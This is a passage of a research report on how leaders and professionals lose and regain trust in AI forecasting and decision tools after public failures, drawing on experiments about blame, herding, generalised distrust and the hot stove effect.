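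Each officer read nine versions of a story in which the US Army uses a new AI technology in a large war, and rated their trust in it after each version. Lushenko varied nine features at random, including the technology's precision, how much control humans kept, who regulated it, and how many civilians died. Because the features varied independently, he could estimate how much each one changed trust.

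Civilian deaths affected officers' trust most. On a scale from 0 to 100, trust was 31 points lower at the highest death toll than when no more than two civilians died. Precision mattered much less. Average trust was 70 for the most precise systems on offer and 59 for the least precise. It was 59 for fully autonomous systems and 68 for those that shared control with a human. Officers trusted regulated systems more than unregulated ones, and it hardly mattered whether the rules were American or international. They did not trust a system more when China or Russia also had it.

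These results suggest that an AI failure that kills many civilians would reduce officers' trust far more than a fall in measured accuracy would. That can be reasonable, because an error rate understates the harm a disaster does. But the story didn't specify whether the deaths resulted from an AI error or from a risk that planners had accepted, so the officers may have been judging the operation as much as the AI.

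Some officers said that no track record would make them trust AI. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but added that AI would be a big part of the military's future. Officers can also accept a tool they distrust. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reported that officers' support for using such technologies can differ from their trust in them, which he considered a serious problem.

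### How policymakers take bad news

Experiments on civilian policymakers have mostly tested how they respond to evidence about policies, not AI. They are still useful here, because a minister who reads that a job-training scheme failed has much the same judgment to make as one who reads that a forecasting system failed.

For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to ask policymakers, staff who run development programmes, and researchers to predict the effects of various programmes. Participants then saw results from academic studies and could revise their predictions. Policymakers initially expected better results than the other two groups did and were more certain, although they knew less about the programmes. Participants revised their views more after good news than after bad news, and they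 paid little attention to how precise a study's estimate was.

The bias towards good news could protect a failing AI system. A minister who championed the system will welcome reports of its successes and may take little notice of its errors, whereas failures weighed more than successes for most of Guo and Yang's drone operators. An opponent might see its failure as good news. If so, one public error would widen the gap between the minister's trust and the opponent's, and might leave the institution's average trust unchanged. This is an extrapolation from development programmes, where most people presumably hope for success.

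Vivalt's *Variance neglect* is named after the failure to take a study's precision into account. This failure matters a lot when an institution reviews a system after an error. Suppose an official has seen 80 good outputs and 20 bad ones, so she expects 80% to be good. An audit of ten more outputs that finds six good should lower her expectation only to 78%. An audit of 1,000 that finds 600 good should lower it to 62%. The success rate is 60% in both audits, so an official who ignores their size will react to them in the same way, and will overreact to the small one or underreact to the large one.

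Some politicians do care about sample size. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2019), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, changed their beliefs in response, and valued studies with larger samples more. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because people can prefer a bigger study when choosing between studies and still forget about precision when they see a single result. A ministry could therefore show its minister the small audit and the large one side by side.

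*Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* reports a more worrying response. A large field experiment showed that a widely used programme did not work, and the researchers told policymakers the result. The policymakers, who had been too optimistic, changed their views in response to the evidence, but they also became less interested in running experiments. If leaders respond to an AI failure in the same way, they will correct their opinion of the system but stop paying for the tests that would show whether its replacement, or its next version, is any better. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that people give up measurement.

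### How far do volunteer results carry over?

In a 2022 article in the *American Journal of Political Science*, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared experiments run on both political elites and ordinary members of the public, and concluded that scholars overstate how differently the two groups respond. He argued that much of the gap in their attitudes to foreign policy comes from traits such as age, sex and education, and less from expertise. This is a good reason not to dismiss volunteer experiments, though his evidence concerned politics and not AI advice.

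Who was in the samples could also explain some of the differences in the AI experiments. Logg's professionals were older than the lay group and almost all men, so the experiment can't separate the effect of expertise from that of age or sex. Kahn and colleagues matched their groups by age and university education. But West Point also trains cadets to use AI, and the experiment can't show whether that training, the selection of cadets or three more years of public experience with AI made them harder to fool.

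Professionals probably also rely less on an algorithm after it makes an error, though the drop may differ in size. Every group took account of some relevant information, such as test results, likely harm or new evidence. The clearest difference is in their initial trust. Volunteers tend to start with high expectations of algorithms, whereas Logg's professionals gave an algorithm no special credit, the Israeli soldiers gave it less credit than they gave a human, and the cadets on balance did not think AI more accurate than people.

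Professionals who start with less trust in a model could lose less of it after an error. Volunteers in Dietvorst's airline task lost confidence in the model partly because they had expected too much of it, and professionals who already expect errors have less reason to lower their expectations. But a smaller loss can be enough to make them stop using a system. If a commander drops any system she trusts less than 70%, a five-point loss will make her drop one she trusted at 72% but not one she trusted at 90%. A public error might therefore reduce professionals' trust by less than volunteers' and still lead a larger share of professionals to stop using the system.

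Which effect is larger will depend on whether the person can rely on the system a little less or has to either approve or ban it, as some senior officers do. Those officers could easily judge it harshly, especially when the failure has killed people.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have shown senior decision-makers an AI error and then tracked how much they relied on the system over time. The experiments on professionals varied the source of the advice, its quality or the stakes, and measured the response in a single sitting. Lushenko says his data can't show how officers' trust changes over time. He cites a 2020 review by Glikson and Woolley, which found that high initial trust in AI erodes as users see it underperform, but that review covers AI users in general.

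Existing data from Kahn's experiment could show whether cadets trust an AI less after it makes a mistake. Each cadet did five easy rounds and then five harder ones, and chance determined whether the advice in each round was right. In the easy rounds, a careful cadet could see when the AI was wrong. The published analysis treats each round separately. Researchers could compare the rounds just after an obvious AI error with those just after good advice, and check whether cadets react as strongly to a human analyst's errors. They would have to control for differences between participants, as in Kovach's face-judging experiment.

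A war college could go further by having officers on a ten-month course make a forecast each week with an AI's help and learn the outcomes as they arrived. Some would see an embarrassing miss early in the course, and others would see the same miss in the spring. Researchers would record how much weight each officer gave the AI's advice in the following weeks and whether the class voted to keep the tool. Classes are small, so several colleges would need to take part.

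Even then, the officers would be responding as individuals, whereas a minister's decision is also shaped by staff who choose which forecasts she sees, lawyers who ask what the contract allows, and people ready to blame her if it goes wrong. Participants in the existing experiments stood to lose at most a small bonus or a chance in a prize draw. Most of the evidence on professionals also comes from armed forces and public bodies, so these experiments don't support applying it to company executives, who may learn within a quarter whether a sales forecast was right.

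## How do blame and career risk shape a leader's response?

A minister who believes an AI forecaster is more accurate than her advisers may still stop using it if she expects a mistake made on its advice to harm her career more than one made on theirs.

### When blame outweighs accuracy

In this invented example, a minister knows that an AI system errs in 10% of cases and a human adviser in 15%. If an error brings her 1 unit of blame whichever advice she followed, her expected blame per decision is 0.10 with the AI and 0.15 with the adviser, so she uses the AI. She will keep preferring it as long as an error made on its advice brings her less than 1.5 times as much blame as an error made on the adviser's, because 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.15.

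| Situation | Blame for an error on AI advice, as a multiple of blame for an error on human advice | Expected blame per decision, AI / human | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any publicised failure | 1.2 | 0.12 / 0.15 | AI |
| After a publicised failure | 2.0 | 0.20 / 0.15 | Human |
| Once AI is standard practice | 0.6 | 0.06 / 0.15 | AI |

A publicised failure raises the ratio because critics can now ask why she trusted a system known to fail. In the second row, she still thinks the AI errs in 10% of cases but switches to the adviser, and makes 30 errors in 200 decisions instead of 20. The vendor would have to cut the AI's error rate below 7.5% to win her back through accuracy alone.

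If using AI becomes standard practice, a leader has to defend refusing it. She is then blamed more for errors made on human advice, so the ratio of blame for AI errors to blame for human errors falls. At a ratio of 0.6, she would keep the AI even if it erred in 24% of cases, much more often than the human adviser. Blame can therefore lead her to keep a bad tool as well as to drop a good one.

Most ministers also care about the harm an error does. Suppose this minister gives the harm from any error as much weight as the blame for an error on human advice. Blame for an AI error would then have to reach 2 units, not 1.5, before she switched. The more weight she gives to harm, the larger a scandal it would take to make her switch.

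The example ignores credit for good decisions, but this simplification may be fairly realistic. The political scientist Christopher Hood argues in *The Blame Game* that officials often care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because the public reacts more strongly to losses than to gains.

### Recommendations as cover

A minister often already has an algorithm's recommendation and must decide whether to go against it. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision-maker who suffers an extra loss when she goes against the algorithm's recommendation and turns out to be wrong.

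Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a minister is deciding whether to evacuate an embassy. A needless evacuation is a loss of 1, and staying through an attack is a loss of 9. She should evacuate if she thinks the chance of an attack is above 10%, the point at which the expected losses are equal. If the AI recommends evacuating and she stays, an attack would also bring her 10 units of blame for ignoring it. Her loss from staying through an attack is then 19, so she evacuates at any risk above 5%. If her ambassador has persuaded her that the true risk is 7%, she evacuates even though she thinks staying is better.

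The distortion is reversed when the AI recommends staying. If a needless evacuation against its advice would add 1 unit to her loss, she will stay at any risk up to about 18%.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger penalty for defying an algorithm makes people follow it more and decide worse, because they stop acting on what only they know. In some cases they decide worse with a recommendation than with no algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess also argue that people are usually penalized less for being too cautious. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test seldom faces an outcry, and a judge who jails a harmless defendant rarely hears about it, because nobody sees what the defendant would have done if released. Recommendations to be cautious are therefore the hardest to ignore. They suggest having the algorithm return "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain, so that people have no recommendation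 to defy.

A public failure probably weakens this kind of cover. If a minister ignores a system whose failure has just been in the newspapers and turns out to be wrong, she can cite that failure in her defence. A mistake would then do her more harm if she had followed the AI and less if she had ignored it, and both changes reduce her reliance on it.

Bail decisions in Kentucky are good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without improving anyone's predictions. Judges could already see a score for each defendant's risk of reoffending or missing court. In June 2011 a new policy added a recommendation not to demand money for release when the score was low or moderate, but didn't change how the scores were calculated. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that lenient decisions in these cases rose by about 50%. Some of the rise came from judges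 who had previously ignored the scores and now had to consider them. Albright estimates that the recommendations themselves increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases.

Her explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, some of the blame now goes to whoever designed the recommendation. She could not observe blame directly, and some judges may have read the recommendation as an instruction from above. She also cites Hausman's study of the US immigration enforcement agency, which released half as many people after it removed its release recommendations. But the agency changed its predictions at the same time, so the Kentucky result better isolates the effect of recommendations.

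### Being wrong in company

Blame also depends on what everyone else did. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information, which is bad for society but can be rational for the manager. The model's key assumption is that able managers see parts of the same truth and so tend to agree, while less able ones see unrelated noise (Moreno de Barreda, 2011, *Reputational Herding*, lecture slides). A manager who errs along with others therefore looks better than one who errs alone.

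Being wrong alone can damage a leader's reputation much more than being wrong with others. In a simple example, two ministers each predict whether a neighbouring government will fall. Half of all ministers are able, and able ones always reach the same view, which is right 80% of the time. The rest guess, and each guess has a 50% chance of being right. If both ministers are wrong, the chance that each is able falls only from 50% to 46%. If one is wrong alone, the chance that she is able falls to 13%, because she can be able only if her colleague guessed and happened to be right.

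In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that this kind of herding doesn't depend on able people's information being correlated, except in degenerate cases, so the idea applies more widely.

If most ministries use the same AI forecaster, a minister who relies on it and misses a coup can point out that most others used it too. She would be more exposed to blame if she had trusted her own regional expert. This is one way standard practice lowers the blame ratio. The effect can reverse quickly. If four of five ministries drop the forecaster after a scandal, the fifth minister will be the only one using it the next time it errs, even though it is no less accurate than before. She may drop it too for that reason, and an outsider could easily mistake the five cancellations for five independent judgments about accuracy.

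### Overriding the machine to look able

Concern for reputation can also lead people to override an algorithm that has never failed. In Weitzner's *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a manager judges a worker who may be better or worse than the firm's algorithm at predicting an outcome. The firm would do best if skilled workers used their own judgment and less skilled ones followed the algorithm. But if only skilled workers overrode it, anyone who did so would look skilled, so less skilled workers sometimes override it even though they know its forecast is better than theirs. Without an algorithm, the manager can judge workers only by their accuracy, so workers do best by reporting honestly.

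Weitzner finds that workers override less accurate algorithms more often, for two reasons. Overriding a weaker algorithm reduces accuracy less. Skilled workers also disagree with it more often, so overriding it becomes a better way to look skilled. If a public failure slightly lowers everyone's estimate of an AI's accuracy, officials may therefore increase their overrides by more than the lower estimate justifies.

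The model works only if some people can beat the algorithm. Weitzner cites research on bail by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which only about 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. The best AI forecasters now roughly match the best people on ordinary questions, so an override should be weaker evidence of talent, though managers may take a while to notice.

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, used a real job market to test the fear of looking dependent on AI. He hired 450 American freelancers to sort images with AI recommendations. A personnel specialist's ratings would decide who got more work at double the pay. Some workers learned that the specialist would see only their accuracy, and others that the specialist would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI.

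Workers in the second situation switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the others, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. This happened even though they knew that the specialist had instructions to judge them only on expected accuracy. Telling them that the specialist had heard about their strong records didn't help. They most feared seeming to lack confidence in their own judgment.

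Workers had reason to worry about being judged for using the AI. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, and tied each rater's pay to the accuracy of the person they were eventually paired with. Raters still marked people down for using the AI. Accepting three more of its recommendations hurt a worker's rating slightly more than getting one answer wrong.

Almog also points out that AI advice leaves a record, whereas advice a colleague gives in a meeting is hard to trace to anyone. Errors made on AI advice are therefore more likely to be discovered, which suggests that the blame ratio in many offices is above 1 even before any scandal.

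Concern for reputation may push leaders away from AI in some offices and towards it in others. Almog's companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), found that people followed AI less when others could see them do so, even though this could not affect their pay. But the paper notes that someone who rarely follows AI may look resistant to new technology. Norms can also change after other people's mistakes. In the interviews reported in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI* (2025), improper uses of AI disturbed some participants, and one said it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work.

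### Choosing which mistake to risk

People who expect a machine to expose their errors may keep working much as before but change which errors they make. In professional tennis, for example, players gained the right to challenge an umpire's call in March 2006. When a player challenges a call, Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball, shows the whole stadium where it landed.

If officials wrongly call a ball "in", the correction normally just gives the point to the other player. A wrong "out" call is harder for the umpire to correct because it stops the rally. The umpire then has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue about that too.

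Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared line calls in 698 men's tennis matches, including 109 played before players could challenge calls. After challenges were introduced, the rate of wrong "in" calls on balls that landed less than 20 mm outside the line rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. The rate of wrong "out" calls on balls less than 20 mm inside the line fell by 4.1 points. There was no clear change in overall accuracy. Within a match, officials became less likely to make the kind of mistake a challenge had just exposed, and this shift was larger after a wrong "out" call.

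Officials moved towards wrong "in" calls, even though challenges corrected 34% of these and only 22% of wrong "out" calls. The awkwardness of correcting a wrong "out" call probably mattered more to them than the chance of being corrected. The evidence is limited because the matches without challenges came from only seven tournaments. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments observed both with and without challenges, the shift shrank by about a third and was no longer statistically significant.

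After a missed attack, a security minister might keep the AI but start acting on its warnings at a 10% chance instead of 30%. She could do this without changing her belief about its accuracy. Anyone who checked only whether she still used the system would conclude that the failure had no effect, but false alarms would increase.

### Who loses trust when a person and an AI work together?

Two experiments in 2026 tested how people judge a human expert whose work an AI checks. In one, reported in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning a semester with an adviser. In half of the versions, the adviser failed to notice that a course was invalid. Depending on the version, the adviser then found the mistake in a rule book, asked an AI to check the plan, or had an AI check it automatically. Every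 student ended up with a valid plan.

Participants rated the adviser's trustworthiness from 1 to 100. Advisers who asked the AI to check scored 83 if they had made no mistake and 67 if they had. Advisers without an AI scored 85 and 64. Trust in the AI didn't change significantly, although it had caught the mistake.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) then repeated the design with 166 people who imagined having their leg scanned for a blood clot. The technician made two mistakes in some versions and none in others, and the final scan was always good. When the researchers combined the two experiments, the expert's mistakes lowered all eight ratings of the human but had no significant effect on ratings of the AI.

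The human made every mistake and the AI was always right, so it was sensible for trust in the human to fall. These results therefore don't show that people forgive machines. Kim and colleagues also did not test whether trust fell significantly more in the human than in the AI, and they inferred who people held responsible from the trust ratings rather than asking them.

However, the AI got no credit for catching the mistakes, and people trusted the human less even though the outcome was right. That gives expert staff a reason to resist an AI checker, because it can expose their mistakes without making anyone more confident in the service. Whether the AI ran automatically or at the human's request made a difference only in the medical experiment. Participants rated the technician's expertise at 5.7 out of 7 when an AI monitored the scan automatically, 5.0 when the technician asked for its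 help, and 4.6 when there was no AI. An institution that wants staff to use a checker may do better to run it on everyone's work than to make each person ask for it.

Neither experiment tested the case that worries a minister most, in which the AI is wrong and a person passes on its advice. Researchers could easily test it by adding to the scanning experiment a few AI mistakes that the technician misses. The best available clue is a 2013 study by Shaffer and others, cited by Weitzner, in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations. If voters are like those patients, "the computer advised it" will be a poor defence for a leader unless following the computer was normal practice.

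### Blaming the tool, the operator or the data

Hood describes three ways officials avoid blame: they argue about what happened, place responsibility with someone else, and adopt procedures that leave them little to answer for. After an AI failure, a leader can say that the system only advised, blame the supplier, or announce that a person will sign off every future output. Who gets the blame affects how people use the system later, though the effects below follow more from the models than from direct evidence.

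Blaming the tool is easiest when an outside company built it, a predecessor bought it and another product could replace it. It is much harder for a leader who championed the purchase, because she would be admitting to bad judgment. If she does blame the tool, she will usually have to suspend or replace it, and the next official who proposes a similar tool will have to explain how it differs. If the real cause was a badly set threshold or a rushed reviewer, the replacement will have the same problem.

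Blaming the operator lets the institution keep the tool. This is easier when a rule requires a person to approve every output, because there is always a named person to blame. The effect on reliance depends on which mistake is punished. If a ministry punishes an analyst for following bad advice, her colleagues will override the AI more often, and actual reliance may fall even though the contract and login figures stay the same. Punishing her for overriding good advice will lead her colleagues to follow the AI even when they know something it doesn't, as in the embassy example.

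Blaming bad data can suit everyone, since an old map or a broken news feed embarrasses neither the supplier nor the person who approved the output. Bad data is also often the true cause. People will probably keep using the system much as before while someone fixes the feed. The risk is that nobody asks why the system gave a confident answer from stale data, or why the reviewer didn't notice.

When the cause of a failure is unclear, as in the dispute over AI's part in the strike on Minab, in Iran, each party can keep to the explanation that harms it least. A department can limit this by recording the AI's forecast, the human adviser's view and the leader's reasons at the time of each important decision.

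It can also review a random sample of decisions, including ones that turned out well. McLaughlin and Spiess note that scrutiny usually follows bad outcomes and falls hardest on people who went against a recommendation. Random reviews would scrutinise people equally whether they followed or overrode the recommendation, which should bring the blame ratio closer to 1. The ratio may not reach 1, since Almog's raters had a financial incentive only to be accurate and still penalised people who followed the AI.

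## Why might distrust spread to other systems and last?

A public failure can make people distrust unrelated AI systems, because many people think AI systems are much alike. The distrust can also outlast the fault that caused it if leaders stop using the system.

### When another agency's algorithm fails

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people on how the failure of one AI system affects people's judgment of others. Most participants read a short story about bad decisions at a government agency, made by an algorithm in some versions and by a person in others. They rated how likely the same kind of decision-maker was to make mistakes at a different agency, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

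One story came from a real case in Arkansas, where an algorithm cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Participants then rated the algorithm or person doing the same job in Kentucky. The table shows this experiment and five others. The effect size is the gap between the two ratings divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

| Failure in the story | People | Expected mistakes elsewhere, after an algorithm failed | After a person failed | Effect size |
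|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability care | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Welfare payments | 300, matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Fraud checks | 202 with technology backgrounds | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Aid to poor families | 201 parents or expectant parents | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| Police monitoring of child abuse | 200 | 5.42 | 4.45 | 0.99 |

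In the police experiment, people also rated how much they would trust a second police department that used the same kind of decision-maker. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 after the algorithm's failure and 4.02 after the person's failure.

Knowing about AI didn't prevent this reaction. The gap was about as large among people who worked or had trained in technology as in the general population. In the unemployment experiment, scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge didn't predict who would generalise more.

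Longoni and colleagues think people see algorithms as outsiders that are all alike. In the unemployment experiment, participants rated how similar algorithms doing such work are to one another at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people doing it. In the statistical analysis, this difference accounted for about 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected mistakes.

Nobody in these experiments read a story without a failure, so the experiments don't show how much trust in the second agency fell. If people already expect algorithms to miscalculate benefits more often than officials do, the ratings would differ even if the story had changed nobody's mind.

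*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included a comparison without wrongdoing. Its 720 participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person, who either followed the rules or deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for late work. They then rated how prone such assistants are in general to immoral acts. The misconduct raised the rating from 2.74 to 3.93 out of 7 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants, so participants also judged other humans in the same job more harshly. The difference between the two increases was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

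In a second experiment with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants judged AIs or humans in general. Ezal's misconduct now damaged the reputation of AIs but not of humans. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but it may be fairly sensible, because adults have met thousands of people and know far less about AI systems, so one case should change their opinion of AIs more. Both experiments concern deliberate harm, and distrust may spread more easily after deliberate harm than after a wrong forecast.

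Distrust of a system can also spread from one of its tasks to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The AI's accuracy differed from task to task. People whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3–4 points higher. Some of this link may come from people who rate technology generously however it performs. Still, a minister who is unhappy with the letters a chatbot writes may well start out doubting its forecasts.

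In *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024), participants who saw one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones, according to Biswas and colleagues' summary. Richardson and colleagues suggest that the bad experience lowers people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together.

### Judging a vendor by its industry

Buyers often know more about an industry's record than about a particular firm's. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) models what happens when outsiders see each group member's past imperfectly and so judge the member partly by the group.

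Suppose a ministry believes that 90% of AI vendors test their forecasting systems properly, and that its background checks pass all of these careful vendors and half of the careless ones. A vendor that passes then has a 95% chance of being careful (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05)). After several scandals at other firms, the ministry believes that only 40% of vendors are careful. The same vendor, having passed the same checks, now has a 57% chance of being careful (0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30)). If the ministry requires 80% before it lets a system advise on decisions, it will now restrict this vendor's system to drafting letters.

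Better checks would have protected the vendor. If they exposed nine in ten careless firms, a vendor that passed would have an 87% chance of being careful, even after the scandals. If they exposed every careless firm, the industry's reputation wouldn't matter.

In a 1993 working paper, Tirole used a model of corruption to explain how a temporary scandal can do permanent damage. Suppose bribes become unusually tempting for a short time and every official who can be tempted takes them. Those officials now have tainted records and little reason to become honest. New officials arrive with clean records, but employers can't tell how long anyone has been in the job, so they suspect the newcomers too. Honesty no longer earns the newcomers better work, so they also take bribes, which justifies the suspicion. In the model, a brief crackdown does not restore honesty. Tirole cautioned that he had only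 an example, not a general proof, of corruption rising more easily than it falls.

AI vendors could fall into a similar trap. Thorough testing is expensive, and a new vendor that expects buyers to use it only for letter-writing for years has little reason to pay for it. But the trap exists only if group members are replaced slowly and buyers can't tell new members from old ones. AI companies replace their models every few months and usually publish release dates, so buyers could judge a new model separately from earlier ones. The companies last longer than their models, though, and a careless company's reputation may still affect how buyers judge its new models.

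### Telling one system from another

People can distinguish between algorithms when given a reason to. In one experiment with 403 participants, Longoni and colleagues told some of them that states hired different contractors, whose algorithms had very little in common. After reading about a failed algorithm in Michigan, those given this explanation rated the risk of mistakes by Arkansas's algorithm at 4.64, compared with 5.28 among those who weren't. Both groups rated the risk of mistakes by a human at about 4.4, and the gap between algorithm and human was no longer significant among those given the explanation.

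Human oversight also removed the gap. Participants gave a rating of 4.30 to an algorithm that only assisted a human official and 5.39 to one that decided alone. But this may have little to do with distrust spreading, because people may expect an official to catch some of the errors.

How journalists label a failure might also matter. In another experiment, people expected fewer mistakes from other brands after a company's brand was blamed (4.21) than from other algorithms after an algorithm was blamed (5.14). However, people assumed that humans had made the brand's decisions, so newspapers that named both the vendor and its AI might limit the damage less than this result suggests.

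The spread of distrust also depended on readers' attitudes to technology. The gap between algorithms and people in how far distrust spread was significant only among participants who scored above about 3.2 on a five-point scale of discomfort with new technology, a little below the average of 3.4. Ministers who like technology may therefore generalise less from a failure than their voters do.

Some generalisation of distrust is justified. Longoni and colleagues argue that American agencies' algorithms are unlikely to resemble one another, because different contractors or agencies build them. That argument is weaker for LLMs, because products with different names may run on the same underlying model, and Spiro and Ding's team found that even models from different companies tend to make the same forecasting errors. An official who switches vendors after a missed coup may therefore end up with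 a system that has the same fault.

Whether an error is a reason to distrust other systems depends on whether they share its cause. A broken news feed affects one installation, but if a model is overconfident about coups, every product built on it probably is too. Neither fault is much reason to distrust a system that forecasts floods.

AI agents also differ in how widely they spread their distrust. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how often agents paid to check a teammate's work. After a failure, agents running on some models checked mainly the teammate that had failed, while others became more cautious towards the whole team. The study concludes that the best policy depends on the environment. Checking every teammate makes sense if they share a cause of failure, but otherwise wastes effort.

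### Why a dropped tool stays dropped

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, traced the hot stove effect, a bias against options that at first look worse than they are, to the habit of repeating whatever has worked. The bias especially affects risky and novel options. Leaders who overrate a tool discover their mistake by continuing to use it, but those who underrate it stop using it and so don't get the evidence that would correct them.

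Suppose 100 ministries each adopt the same forecasting tool for different questions. The tool is right 80% of the time, and a ministry drops it if at least 40% of its forecasts have missed by the first review. If that review comes after 5 forecasts, two misses are enough and about 26 ministries drop the tool, but if it comes after 20, it takes eight misses and only about 3 do.

If the 26 ministries had kept using the tool, about 24 of them would have seen its miss rate fall below 40% by the twentieth forecast. They stopped, so they never learn this. Reviewing more often doesn't help, because about 31 ministries would drop the tool if they applied the rule after every forecast from the fifth to the twentieth.

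Waiting has a price when the tool is bad. The table compares the good tool with one that is right only half the time.

| Review comes after | Chance of dropping a tool that is right 80% of the time | Chance of dropping a tool that is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 forecasts | 26% | 81% |
| 20 forecasts | 3% | 87% |

The later review protects good tools and catches slightly more bad ones, but users of a bad tool have to keep using it for another 15 forecasts, about 7 or 8 of them wrong. Denrell and March identified a general form of this trade-off, in which slower learning or a less reliable memory of past results makes people less likely to reject good options too early but more likely to persist with poor ones. A ministry can avoid much of the harm by scoring the forecasts without acting on them until the review.

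The bias persists even if a disappointed user only uses the tool less, rather than giving it up. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives the example of an option whose results average zero, which for a forecasting tool could mean that it does exactly as well as the staff. A user tries it twice, then ten more times if the average result is above zero, or once more if it is not.

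Suppose a user's first two results average +1. She then sees ten more, which will average about zero, so her overall average should fall to 2/12, or 0.17. If the first two average −1, she sees only one more, which should bring her average to −2/3, or −0.67. A bad first impression therefore fades much less than a good one. Over many users, the average opinion is −0.14, measured in units of the typical variation between results, and 59% of users end up with a negative opinion of a tool that is just as good as the staff.

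These users average everything they have seen, so they aren't making a mistake in reasoning. Denrell also proves that, under standard assumptions, most people who follow Bayes's rule perfectly will still underestimate the option. A minority with high opinions balances them, so the average opinion is correct.

Denrell cites experiments that support the effect in individuals, and field research by Dittmar and Duchin in which the effect can explain how much risk company executives take. This makes the effect plausible for the people this report covers, though the executives' decisions were not about AI.

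Institutions that drop a tool may lose both data and what they had learned about when to trust it. In *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007), a decision-maker who keeps accepting opportunities gets increasingly precise information about them, but a single rejection returns that information to its starting level. In a ministry, an analyst might know that the tool forecasts elections well and coups poorly. If she moves to another job while the tool is suspended, her successor will have to rediscover this through new errors.

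### When institutions copy each other

When institutions abandon a forecasting tool because others have, they are much more likely to all give up a good one. Leaders have a reason to copy each other, because it is risky for them to be the only ones still using a discredited tool.

If ten ministries each review the 80% tool after five forecasts of their own, and all of them withdraw as soon as one does, there is a 95% chance that all ten will stop using it. If the others withdrew only after three had done so, the chance would still be 51%.

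The same ministries could have pooled their results. Together they have 50 forecasts, and the chance that at least 40% of them miss is about one in a thousand. This assumes that the ministries asked about separate events, which they could check in a shared register of scored forecasts. The register would also help with the problem in Tirole's model, because buyers could judge each vendor on its own record.

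### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

Slovic's *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) argued that technological and social changes systematically destroy trust in those who manage risks. *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013) quotes his claim that "trust is much easier to destroy than to create". He based this claim on college students' responses, which showed that bad events lowered trust much more than good events raised it.

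Research on automation gives some support to the idea that distrust lasts. For most of the drone operators Guo and Yang studied, failures changed trust more than successes did. *Trust Between AI Agents* found that trust returned more slowly after a failure than it had formed, and that several failures close together did more lasting damage than the same number spread out. AI agents may have learned this pattern from human writing, so they are weak evidence about people.

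Other evidence limits the claim. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, about the nuclear power industry and the food supply, in which people's reactions to news depended on their existing trust as well as on whether the news was good or bad. The policymakers Vivalt and Coville studied changed their views more after good news than after bad news. Biswas's participants changed their views in the right direction after seeing the AI succeed or fail, but only about half as far as Bayes's rule implies. People who react this slowly will keep some trust after a failure, but they will also take longer to regain what they lost.

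Good news and bad news are also hard to compare fairly. A year without an accident is weak evidence that a nuclear plant is well run, because badly run plants usually avoid accidents too. A cover-up is strong evidence of bad management, so people are right to react more to it.

Forecasts have the same property, and its strength depends on how confident they are. With the 90% forecasts discussed earlier, it took five hits to make up for a miss. Suppose instead that a forecaster gives events a 70% chance, and that these events happen 70% of the time if it is calibrated and 55% if it is overconfident. Two hits are enough to make up for a miss in this case. A leader who needs ten hits to forgive a missed 70% forecast is showing the excessive asymmetry that Slovic's claim would predict.

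### What can bring a dropped tool back

Competitors who keep using a tool produce evidence of its accuracy that former users no longer collect. If a ministry dropped the tool after two misses in five forecasts, then saw it miss only three of its next 15 for a neighbouring government, the combined record would be five misses in 20, or 25%, well below the ministry's 40% limit.

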